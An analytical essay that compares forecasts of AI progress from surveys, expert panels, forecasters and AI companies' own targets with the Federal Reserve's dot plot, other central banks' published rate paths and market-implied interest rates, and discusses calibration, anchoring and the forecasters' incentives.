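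Half of the survey was about five benchmarks. RE-Bench has machine learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and FrontierMath contains extremely hard math problems. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column is the median participant's expected rise divided by the actual rise.

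| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those from the earlier contests. Two were almost exactly right, and one was too high. On Cybench, some participants based their forecasts on how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because these might draw attention from regulators and the press. On SWE-bench Verified, many participants expected companies to train specifically for the test. Companies did, but scores still rose more slowly than the median forecast.

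Some of the forecasts' accuracy was luck. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2 percent to about 25 percent within a month or so of the benchmark's release. The median forecast made before o3 was around 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterward was around 10 percent too high. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined median of 40 percent. The RE-Bench result came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and models that nobody tested might have scored higher. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, so scores from before and after it are hard to compare.

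The rest of the survey covered AI's effects on the world, and the forecasts there were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and was already out of date. Correcting it to about $6.4 billion would not have been enough, because many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling gives only $19.2 billion.

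They also predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did.

Participants could add a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer, though fewer than half did. On the five benchmarks, 70 to 87 percent of those ranges contained the result, with an average of 81 percent. On revenue, only 58 percent did. The benchmark average is close to the 80 percent expected from perfect calibration, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because everyone answering a question was forecasting the same outcome. If progress had been a bit faster that year, many of their ranges would have missed at once.

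### Forecasts that resolved in 2026

The improvement did not carry over to a broader group. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a panel new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff at policy think tanks.

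In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 14 percent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The jump was less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader of that post pointed out, the problem set contained only 15 problems, so the score meant five solved problems. When the survey opened, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Even so, the experts expected AI to take five more years to reach a level that it reached within weeks.

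The same thing happened in spring 2026 with the task time horizon. LEAP asked about a stricter version, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time rather than half the time. The best measured figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

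An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. That is roughly the long-run pace since 2019 and much slower than the pace of the year before. The panel made this forecast even though its members had become more impressed with AI. When asked again how AI in 2040 would rank among technologies, on a 10-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

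*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more of the panel's forecasts with events. Todd reported having predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030, more than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But the forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd belongs to the panel being scored and chose which questions to discuss.

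The biggest miss was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of that kind, and their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

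An early solution doesn't by itself prove a 60 percent forecast for 2040 wrong, since the forecasters thought a solution by then was more likely than not. But someone who expected one within two years would have given a much higher probability.

LEAP has also covered AI's ability to forecast. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with people's, and the median superforecaster expected AI to beat its human baseline by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Several systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment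 sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

### The bullish forecasters in 2026

People who expected fast progress underestimated it in 2026 too, though by less. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted in January that the longest task time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by December. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR has since changed its tasks, so both of Cotra's numbers will be hard to score.

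Cotra's ten other predictions for the year are easier to check. In each of five areas, Cotra gave AI an 80 percent chance of managing one task by December and a 20 percent chance of managing a harder one. If those probabilities were well calibrated, about five of the ten should happen. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had played a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 mathematics Olympiad. It could probably also produce a simple story-based video game, and it had arguably done research worthy of a top mathematics journal. No AI had planned a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

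Some forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted. By July, with more data, their estimate was closer to 75 percent. But coding agents improved faster in early 2026 than even this group had come to expect, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario also underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

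AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The questions concern the end of December, so nobody can score the answers yet. On the evidence so far, underestimation of AI progress shrank in 2025 among AI Digest's respondents, persisted in the wider LEAP panel, and returned in 2026 even among forecasters who had done well the year before.

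### How far AI forecasters err together

Economists who forecast interest rates make such similar errors that averaging their forecasts hardly helps. AI forecasters disagree more. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual one, which couldn't have happened if everyone had made the same errors.

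Most of that tournament's resolved questions were not about AI progress, but on the four that were, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened. In LEAP, forecasts of the 80 percent time horizon from experts, superforecasters and the public were within half an hour of each other, and a single new model nearly exceeded all three. Forecasts from the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were also mostly statistically indistinguishable, so relying on a different profession would not have helped much.

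The forecasts at least varied enough that some were nearly right. The top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. In the 2018 Blue Chip survey, by contrast, even the highest and lowest forecasts of the federal funds rate were mostly far off. But it is hard to know in advance which AI forecasters to listen to. Cotra ranked high in 2025 but then made a series of forecasts for 2026 that were too low, and the superforecasters' long record of accuracy did not help them on AI in the 2022 tournament.

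Like CBO's overlapping five-year forecasts, the AI forecasts provide less evidence than the number of questions suggests. Those made since 2021 cover about five years, and language models improved quickly throughout. If progress slowed, a forecaster who had learned to raise every estimate would start to overestimate it. Similarly, interest rate forecasters who had corrected for their old bias would have made the opposite error in 2026.

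### Who took part in the 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through X and its own newsletter, so they were already interested in AI, and few other groups would have given similar answers. Almost three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 percent expected them by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

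The best evidence that this helped them comes from FrontierMath. AI Digest's participants forecast a score of 40 percent for the end of 2025. About eight months later, with more information, Todd forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was still above most of the LEAP panel. So AI Digest's group expected a higher score a year sooner, and was right. Some of the difference may come from the starting point. Participants who answered after o3's release saw OpenAI's figure of about 25 percent, while Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave at most about 19 percent.

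Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later, though the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a selection effect, because nearly everyone in the sample was bullish by ordinary standards. The comparison is between people who expected very fast progress and people who expected fairly fast progress, so it doesn't show how sceptics would have done.

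The forecast horizon matters too. The survey's participants forecast one year ahead, while the 2022 tournament's participants forecast nearly three years ahead, over a period that included the release of ChatGPT and the models that followed it. Unexpectedly fast progress causes smaller forecast errors over one year than over three. But LEAP's programming and time horizon forecasts covered about a year or less and were still too low, which suggests that a shorter horizon can't fully explain the difference.

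Selection probably explains much of the better result in 2025, but nobody can say how much, because no group of ordinary forecasters answered the same questions at the same time. A bullish group will also look skilled in any year of fast progress. AI Digest's 2026 survey is a somewhat better test, since many of the same people may have taken part, and the 2026 results so far suggest that even their forecasts will prove too low on some questions.

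## Forecasts by the institutions that control the outcome

Unlike private economists, the officials behind the Fed's dot plot help to set the policy rate, so their forecasts are partly statements about their own future behaviour. AI companies are in a similar position when they forecast their own progress, because they decide how much money and computing power to devote to it.

### What a dot means

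Policymakers mark the dot plot with the interest rates they consider appropriate given their own forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation, according to the San Francisco Fed's *The Evolution of Disagreement in the Dot Plot* (2023). The Fed has published the dots every quarter since 2012, but it waits five years to reveal who drew which dot.

Each dot in the Federal Reserve's dot plot shows the interest rate that one policymaker would choose, even if they expect to lose the vote, so it isn't a plain prediction. It isn't a promise either, because a policymaker whose view of inflation changes will usually want a different rate. The median dot is the middle of these individual views rather than a plan that the committee has agreed on.

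Policymakers who agree about the economy can also project different interest rates. The San Francisco Fed found that differences over the economic outlook explained only about a third of the variation in disagreement about rates. The rest came from other factors, such as how much inflation each policymaker will tolerate.

A dot also leaves out how confident the policymaker is. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, complained in The Wall Street Journal's *The Federal Reserve's Dot Plot Predicament* that "you can't communicate just how uncertain you really are" with a handful of dots.

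The Federal Reserve (2021) described policymakers' projections as forecasts of the most likely outcome for the economy, which can differ from the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a policymaker sees an 80 percent chance that the right rate next year will be 3 percent, and a 20 percent chance that a recession will call for 1 percent. The policymaker puts the dot at 3, but the average is 2.6. Over many such years, the dots would be 0.4 points too high on average, with an RMSE of 0.89, against 0.80 for someone who always forecast 2.6. But the dots would have the lower mean absolute error (the average size of the misses, ignoring their signs), at 0.40 against 0.64. So the dots can look biased even if the policymaker made no mistake, and which forecaster looks more accurate can depend on the score.

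Some central banks do not publish interest rate forecasts that outsiders can score. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England instead base their economic forecasts on the policy rates that markets expect, according to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025).

### How accurate the dots have been

The best evidence comes from *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026), a Fed staff paper. It compares the dots with consensus surveys, several forecasts derived from market prices, and statistical models that predict each economic variable from recent values of all the variables. The dots had smaller errors than these alternatives at many forecast horizons.

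Policymakers presumably know more than outsiders about their own intentions, which could explain part of the result. But a central bank may also be slow to depart from a path it has published, for fear of looking unreliable, and this would make the path more accurate without making anyone better at forecasting. The timing also helped the Fed's accuracy, because the dots began while it was still committed to a rate near zero.

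The alternatives are also easy to beat, because professional forecasts of short-term rates had little or no skill beyond a year or so. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, called the Fed a bad forecaster, which is compatible with Engstrom's result because other forecasters could be worse.

Engstrom's second finding is about the people who read the dots. The Fed updates them only once a quarter, so they can go out of date in between. To test whether private forecasters lean on the old ones, Engstrom checked whether their errors depend on how far they have moved from the previous quarter's dots. In simplified form, the test estimates

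forecast error = a + b × (current private forecast − last median dot)

If forecasters use new information well, b should be zero, because nothing they already know should predict their error. Suppose the last median dot was 3.0 percent, and the consensus has since risen to 3.4 because of bad inflation news. If forecasters have fully accounted for the news, the rate should end up at about 3.4 on average. If they are still giving the old dot too much weight, the rate will end up higher on average, perhaps at 3.6. The average error, forecast minus outcome, is then −0.2, and b is negative.

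Engstrom found that the gap predicts the errors of survey forecasts. The same pattern appeared more weakly in market expectations, as in early 2022, and it remained after Engstrom controlled for economic conditions and the term premium. When the consensus has moved away from the last dots, it probably hasn't moved far enough.

This doesn't prove that the dots cause the delay, because survey forecasters were already slow to update before the dots existed. Engstrom says the dots added to that tendency. But *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand* (Martinez and Sinclair, 2025) also argues that the Fed's projections anchor expectations at the meetings between releases.

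### How markets react to new dots

Investors don't take the dots literally. *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (D'Amico, King and Torralba, Chicago Fed, 2026) compares the surprise in each median dot with how far market-implied rates for the same date moved when the dots came out. The surprise is the difference between the actual median and what market participants told the New York Fed they expected before the release. The study covers 43 releases between September 2015 and June 2026.

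A surprise of 0.25 percentage points in the dots moved market rates by about 0.05 points on the day. Rates would have moved by the full 0.25 points if investors had treated the dots as commitments. The move was nearly the same in the half hour around the release, so the chair's press conference afterwards doesn't explain why it was small. Greater disagreement among the policymakers made little difference to the reaction.

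Kashkari's colleagues often remind people that the dots aren't a promise. The Chicago Fed's estimates suggest that at least the investors whose trades set prices don't treat them as one, although The Wall Street Journal reported that market participants often do.

Markets could react to the dots because investors learn something about the economy or something about the Fed. To separate the two, the study controlled for surprises in the Fed's growth and inflation forecasts, and the effect of the dots barely changed. So investors seem to learn from the dots mostly how the Fed would respond to a given economy.

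Investors seem to react too little on the day. In the study's model, a surprise of 0.25 points about the rate two years ahead raises market expectations by 0.18 points after about two quarters, and the policy rate also ends up about 0.18 points higher than it otherwise would have been. So about 70 percent of the surprise in the dots came true, but investors priced in only 20 percent of it at first. These estimates are rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval about 0.4 points wide around the final figure, and the evidence that the dots predict rates two years ahead is weak.

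This seems to contradict Engstrom, who found that forecasters rely too much on the dots, but slow updating would explain both results. A forecaster who takes two quarters to accept the new dots will also take too long to abandon them when the news changes.

The Fed may soon stop publishing the dots. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, didn't submit a dot in June 2026, leaving 18 instead of 19, and opened a review of how the Fed communicates. Hoffman thinks Warsh is probably right that the chart is more trouble than it's worth. Money and Banking's *Dot-ology* argued for keeping it because the dots make it possible to estimate how the Fed reacts to the economy, and the Chicago Fed's results support that argument. Dropping the dots would remove projections that go out of date between meetings but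 were often more accurate than the alternatives.

### Published rate paths in three other countries

New Zealand's central bank began publishing its expected path for the 90-day bank bill rate in 1997. Norway's and Sweden's began publishing paths for their policy rates in 2005 and 2007. Kool and Thornton (2012), in *How Effective Is Central Bank Forward Guidance?*, compared these paths with a no-change forecast. The table shows how much smaller the central bank's mean absolute error was, in percentage points. Bold figures are statistically significant.

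| Quarters ahead | New Zealand | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | **0.33** | **0.38** |
| 2 | **0.11** | **0.51** | **0.53** |
| 3 | 0.11 | **0.53** | **0.56** |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

Norway's and Sweden's central banks clearly beat the no-change forecast up to three quarters ahead. Their longer-range forecasts are too few to judge, with only 12 for Norway and eight for Sweden at eight quarters ahead. New Zealand's central bank, which had the longest record, had almost no advantage over the no-change forecast. Goodhart and Lim (2011) similarly found that its forecasts had no predictive power beyond two quarters.

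Most of the gains are no longer significant if the errors are squared first. Kool and Thornton suggest that this is because the paths, which did well in ordinary times, missed by a very wide margin in late 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

Kool and Thornton then asked whether publishing a path helped private forecasters. They used monthly surveys of forecasts 3 and 12 months ahead to see whether forecasters' errors shrank relative to two benchmarks once the central bank started publishing. The benchmarks were the no-change forecast and the errors of forecasters in a similar country whose central bank published no path. They compared New Zealand with Australia, Norway with Canada, and Sweden with the United Kingdom.

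The estimated improvement depended heavily on the benchmark. In Sweden, the average error in forecasting the 3-month rate a year ahead fell by 0.84 points relative to the no-change forecast, but by a statistically insignificant 0.34 points relative to British forecasters. In Norway, it fell by 0.60 points relative to no change and by an insignificant 0.28 points relative to Canada. The improvement had also begun before either bank published anything. Swedish forecasters beat the no-change rule by 0.87 points in the 18 months before the first published path and by 0.77 points afterwards.

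The average error of year-ahead forecasts in New Zealand rose relative to Australia, by 0.95 points for the 3-month rate and 0.64 points for the 10-year yield. Neither error changed significantly relative to a rule that predicts no change in rates, so something specific to Australia may explain part of the increase.

The United States shows why the second benchmark is needed. From August 2003 to December 2005 the Fed hinted at future rates in its statements, and private forecasts a year ahead improved by 1.27 points relative to a no-change forecast. But the Fed raised its rate by 3.25 points between June 2004 and December 2005, so the no-change forecast was easy to beat. Relative to British forecasters, the improvement was only 0.05 points.

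The published paths made private forecasters agree more. In New Zealand, this happened while their forecasts were getting worse relative to Australia's. Kool and Thornton connect the increased agreement with theories in which a strong public signal leads people to collect less information of their own. The forecasts then look more certain, but they all rely heavily on one official forecast, which may be wrong.

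### What AI companies have said about their own progress

Central banks publish numerical forecasts on a schedule, with fixed definitions. AI companies' forecasts mostly come from interviews, livestreams and blog posts, and many lack exact criteria for judging whether they were right.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later, AI wasn't writing 90 percent of code in general, although Amodei said that autumn that it was doing so within Anthropic. He hadn't specified whose code he meant or how to count code that a person had edited. Most listeners probably took him to mean code in general, and on that reading the forecast was wrong.

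OpenAI set a goal that is easier to check. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

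On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It gave figures from inside the company:

- By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents' work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.
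- The agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.
- Agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several levels of difficulty.
- More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once.

The first two figures measure how much the researchers use AI, not whether it can do an intern's job. OpenAI itself said such measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The last two are more relevant, but four to eight hours is far less than a few days. Outside evidence, such as METR's rough estimate of a 12-hour task time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, makes the claim more believable.

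Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. This is the main weakness of OpenAI's claim. OpenAI probably met its goal as it defined it, but another company could have defined an intern as someone who chooses sensible experiments without much help. The same evidence might then count as a miss, because OpenAI's own figures showed that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents did.

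### Targets and forecasts

A target is what an organisation is trying to do, and a forecast is what it expects to happen. Altman's remark about failing shows that the intern was a target. But The Information called it a "very specific prediction", and the headline *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* (Shah, 2025) presented the second goal as something that would happen. Something similar happens when people read the dots as commitments.

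It's unfair to score a target as if it were a forecast. Missing its goal wouldn't have shown bad judgment by OpenAI, because companies often set targets they expect to miss some of the time. For the same reason, meeting the goal doesn't show much foresight. We would need to know what chance of success OpenAI gave itself in October 2025. A company that sets ten targets, gives each a 50 percent chance and meets five is perfectly calibrated, although the press would report five failures.

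Targets are still informative. A company that names a date will usually put people and computing power into meeting it, so the announcement should make the outcome more likely, but readers can't tell from the announcement how likely it is.

The wording can also change before the deadline. In a later post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems working with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes this as backing away from the original goal. The September 2026 post gives the same date for an "automated AI researcher" that works under human supervision. Anyone scoring the goal in 2028 will have to choose which version to use.

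The Fed revises its dots too, but it dates each new set and keeps the old ones on record in the same format, so a reader can compare the December forecast for a given year with the June one. With OpenAI's goal, it isn't clear whether the company changed its forecast, its ambition or only its description.

### Inside information, anchoring and motives

Inside information probably helps AI companies as it helps the Fed. A company knows which models it is training and how they perform before anyone else, so its forecasts for the next few months should be better than outsiders'. But the Fed's advantage seems to come mostly from knowing how it will react to the economy, and it can set the rate it wants, whereas a company can't decide that a research idea will work. Inside information should therefore help less with a goal that needs a new discovery than with one that mainly needs money or engineering.

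Companies do have some control over the pace and can slow down. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the same weekend as the announcement about the research intern, the company's chief scientist published a call for the industry to slow down. A company's forecast of its progress therefore depends on its future safety decisions, just as a dot depends on the economic outlook.

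AI companies have less control over AI progress than a rate-setting committee has over its rate. In August OpenAI restricted work on a new model, Astra. Over the following week, computing power allocated to such models fell by 59 percent in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved to other models, which made up about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction therefore probably slowed research as a whole much less than it slowed work on Astra.

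Nobody seems to have tested whether AI forecasters rely on companies' statements as private economists rely on the Fed's dots. The closest evidence comes from AI Digest's 2025 survey, where an out-of-date revenue figure partly explained why participants' forecasts were too low. That figure was a past measurement, not a company forecast, so it's only weak evidence that an official date could have a similar effect.

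Engstrom's test would work for AI if companies published numerical forecasts regularly. Researchers could then check whether outsiders' errors depend on how far their forecasts had moved from the last company figure. There are currently too few company forecasts, and their wording changes too often, to do this or to compare their accuracy with that of outsiders' forecasts. If many forecasters expect automated AI research in 2028, some may just be repeating OpenAI's date, as New Zealand's forecasters may have been repeating their central bank's path.

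A central bank's motives also differ from those of other forecasters, because it publishes its projected path for interest rates partly to influence people. Long-term rates depend on what investors expect it to do. *Optimal forward guidance in monetary policy* argues that the public therefore can't trust such projections blindly, and finds systematic differences between the Fed's forecasts of growth and inflation and those of private forecasters. But a central bank that misleads people too often loses its ability to influence them, which gives it a reason to be accurate.

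AI companies need to raise money and hire researchers, and both are easier if people expect fast progress. OpenAI announced its research goals the same week it completed a restructuring that, as Shah noted, opened new ways to raise capital. This incentive is a reason to suspect that its dates are optimistic, but it isn't evidence that they are. A company can also have reasons to play down its progress, for example to avoid new regulation.

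A forecaster with a motive to exaggerate can still be more accurate than a neutral one who errs in the other direction. Outsiders have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, so a company that slightly exaggerates a good private forecast could come closer to the truth than they do. We can't tell from the incentives alone whether this happens.

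## Forecasts read from market prices

Investors buy and sell contracts whose value depends on future interest rates, and anyone can calculate from the prices the rates at which those trades would break even. These rates form a market-implied path that changes every trading day. Unlike economists answering a survey, investors lose money when they are wrong.

### From a price to a rate path

The most direct source is federal funds futures, which have traded in Chicago since October 1988. Piazzesi and Swanson (2008) explain how they work in *Futures prices as risk-adjusted forecasts of monetary policy*. Two parties agree today on a rate for some future month, and neither pays anything at the start. When the month ends, the buyer receives one month's interest on $5 million, at a rate equal to the agreed rate minus that month's average federal funds rate. If the difference is negative, the buyer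 pays instead.

Suppose the agreed rate for March is 3.75 percent, and the federal funds rate then averages 3.50 percent. The buyer receives 0.25 percent of $5 million, divided by twelve, which is about $1,042. If most traders had expected 3.50 percent, many would have bought at 3.75, pushing the agreed rate down. The agreed rate should therefore settle near what traders expect. The buyer's profit is proportional to the agreed rate minus the actual rate, which is also the forecast error, so a study of profits on futures is also a study of forecast accuracy.

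Treasury yields also imply a path for future interest rates. Suppose a one-year Treasury yields 4 percent and a two-year Treasury yields 4.5 percent. After two years, $100 in the two-year Treasury grows to $109.20. In the one-year Treasury, $100 grows to $104 after a year and has to earn 5 percent in the second year to catch up. That 5 percent is the implied one-year yield a year from now. Repeating the calculation with longer maturities extends the path to 30 years.

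Under the expectations hypothesis, implied rates like this one equal investors' forecasts, give or take a constant. The hypothesis can fail even if investors forecast perfectly. Someone who buys the two-year Treasury might have to sell it early at a loss, and may want extra return for that risk, called a term premium. The 5 percent could then be an expected rate of 4.5 percent plus a term premium of 0.5 points, and we couldn't work out the split from the price alone.

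### How accurate the implied paths have been

Piazzesi and Swanson compared futures rates with actual rates from October 1988 to December 2005. The table shows how far the futures rate exceeded the actual rate on average, in percentage points. The last two columns, converted from their annualised estimates, separate contracts bought in recessions from the rest.

| Months ahead | All contracts | Outside recessions | In recessions |
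|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.09 |

The bias is small in ordinary times and large in recessions, although the sample contains only two recessions. Futures were especially poor predictors around turning points. When the Fed had already started cutting rates before a recession, futures prices still implied high rates.

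Futures prices were still among the best forecasts available. Earlier studies cited by Piazzesi and Swanson found them more accurate than statistical models, monetary policy rules and forecasts derived from Treasury bills. However, the Fed's dots, which are its policymakers' own rate projections, have since had smaller errors than several market-based forecasts.

*Monetary Policy Expectation Errors* (Schmeling, Schrimpf and Steffensen, 2022) extended the record to September 2021 and to 12 months ahead by adding overnight index swaps, which exchange a fixed rate for the average overnight rate over a period. Implied rates were between 0.04 and 0.18 percentage points too high on average. These errors look smaller partly because they are for the average rate over the whole period, not the rate in its last month.

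Investors failed to foresee falls in the interest rate more often than rises. Prices of futures covering the next six months correctly implied a rise in 47 percent of months and a fall in 30 percent. In 18 percent of months the rate fell when prices had implied a rise, and in only 4 percent it rose when they had implied a fall. Investors also misjudged the size of cuts. In 36 percent of the cases where they correctly expected a cut, it was at least 0.25 points bigger than prices had implied, compared with 4 percent for rises. The sample ends before the Fed's rapid increases of 2022 and 2023, so the finding that rises are easy to foresee might not hold with newer data.

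Longer paths are much harder to score. The US swap data begin in December 2001, so they cover about 20 separate 12-month periods, and only a few separate ten-year periods have passed since futures began trading. The evidence from Treasuries agrees with the evidence from futures. According to the studies Piazzesi and Swanson review, holders of Treasuries earned more than short-term lenders on average, over many periods and maturities. This roughly means that the path of short-term rates implied by Treasury yields was too high, as the surveys' five-year forecasts were.

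Economists try to correct long-range forecasts read from market prices by using statistical models to estimate and remove the term premium. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, used four such models to estimate the short-term real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Many estimates of this long-run rate fell for decades but have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, so a forecaster who relied on the 2020 figure would already have had to revise it by that much.

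### A premium or a mistake

Suppose the policy rate is 4 percent today, futures imply 3.3 percent in six months, and the rate turns out to be 3 percent. Investors may have expected 3 percent, with the other 0.3 points being a term premium, or they may have expected 3.3 percent and the Fed cut more than they thought it would. The prices and the outcome are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

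The standard test of the expectations hypothesis can't separate the two explanations either. It estimates

actual change in rate = a + b × (implied rate − today's rate)

If implied rates are accurate forecasts on average, a is zero and b is one. In the example, the rate fell by 1 point when the market implied a fall of 0.7, a ratio of about 1.4. Schmeling and colleagues estimated b at 1.44 for 12-month swaps and above one for every contract they tested. The implied changes explained up to 71 percent of the variation in actual changes, but they were too small.

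Piazzesi and Swanson's results are consistent with a premium that varies with the business cycle. Employment growth and the futures rate itself, both known at the time, explained 39 percent of the variation in profits on six-month contracts. Some traders seem to have noticed, since those who weren't hedging another business bought heavily in late 2000, a few months before profits on these contracts soared. If the profits were a premium for risk, banks, which use futures to protect themselves against interest rate changes, were paying the other traders for insurance. Competition might not have removed the premium because traders face limits on the size of their positions, and may be least willing to take risks in a recession, when their own jobs are in danger. Piazzesi and Swanson don't insist on this explanation, and use "risk premia" to mean predictable profits, whatever the cause.

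Schmeling and colleagues measured the premium directly by using the Blue Chip survey as a record of what investors expected. The premium is the futures rate minus the survey forecast, and the mistake is the survey forecast minus the actual rate. The average premium was slightly negative, and mistakes accounted for essentially all the variation in profits. Mistakes also better explain why futures buyers made money. Buyers profit when rates fall, which tends to happen in recessions, so the contract works as insurance for them. People normally accept a lower return on insurance, but these buyers earned a higher one.

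Cieslak's *Short-rate expectations and unexpected returns in treasury bonds* (2018) also found that investors made their largest mistakes in downturns, when they expected higher rates than the Fed went on to set. At a one-year horizon, errors about the real rate accounted for 80 percent of the variance in forecast errors, while errors about inflation accounted for little. More than half of that 80 percent came from the Fed cutting more aggressively than the public expected. Schmeling and colleagues think investors were still learning how the Fed responds to rare, severe shocks.

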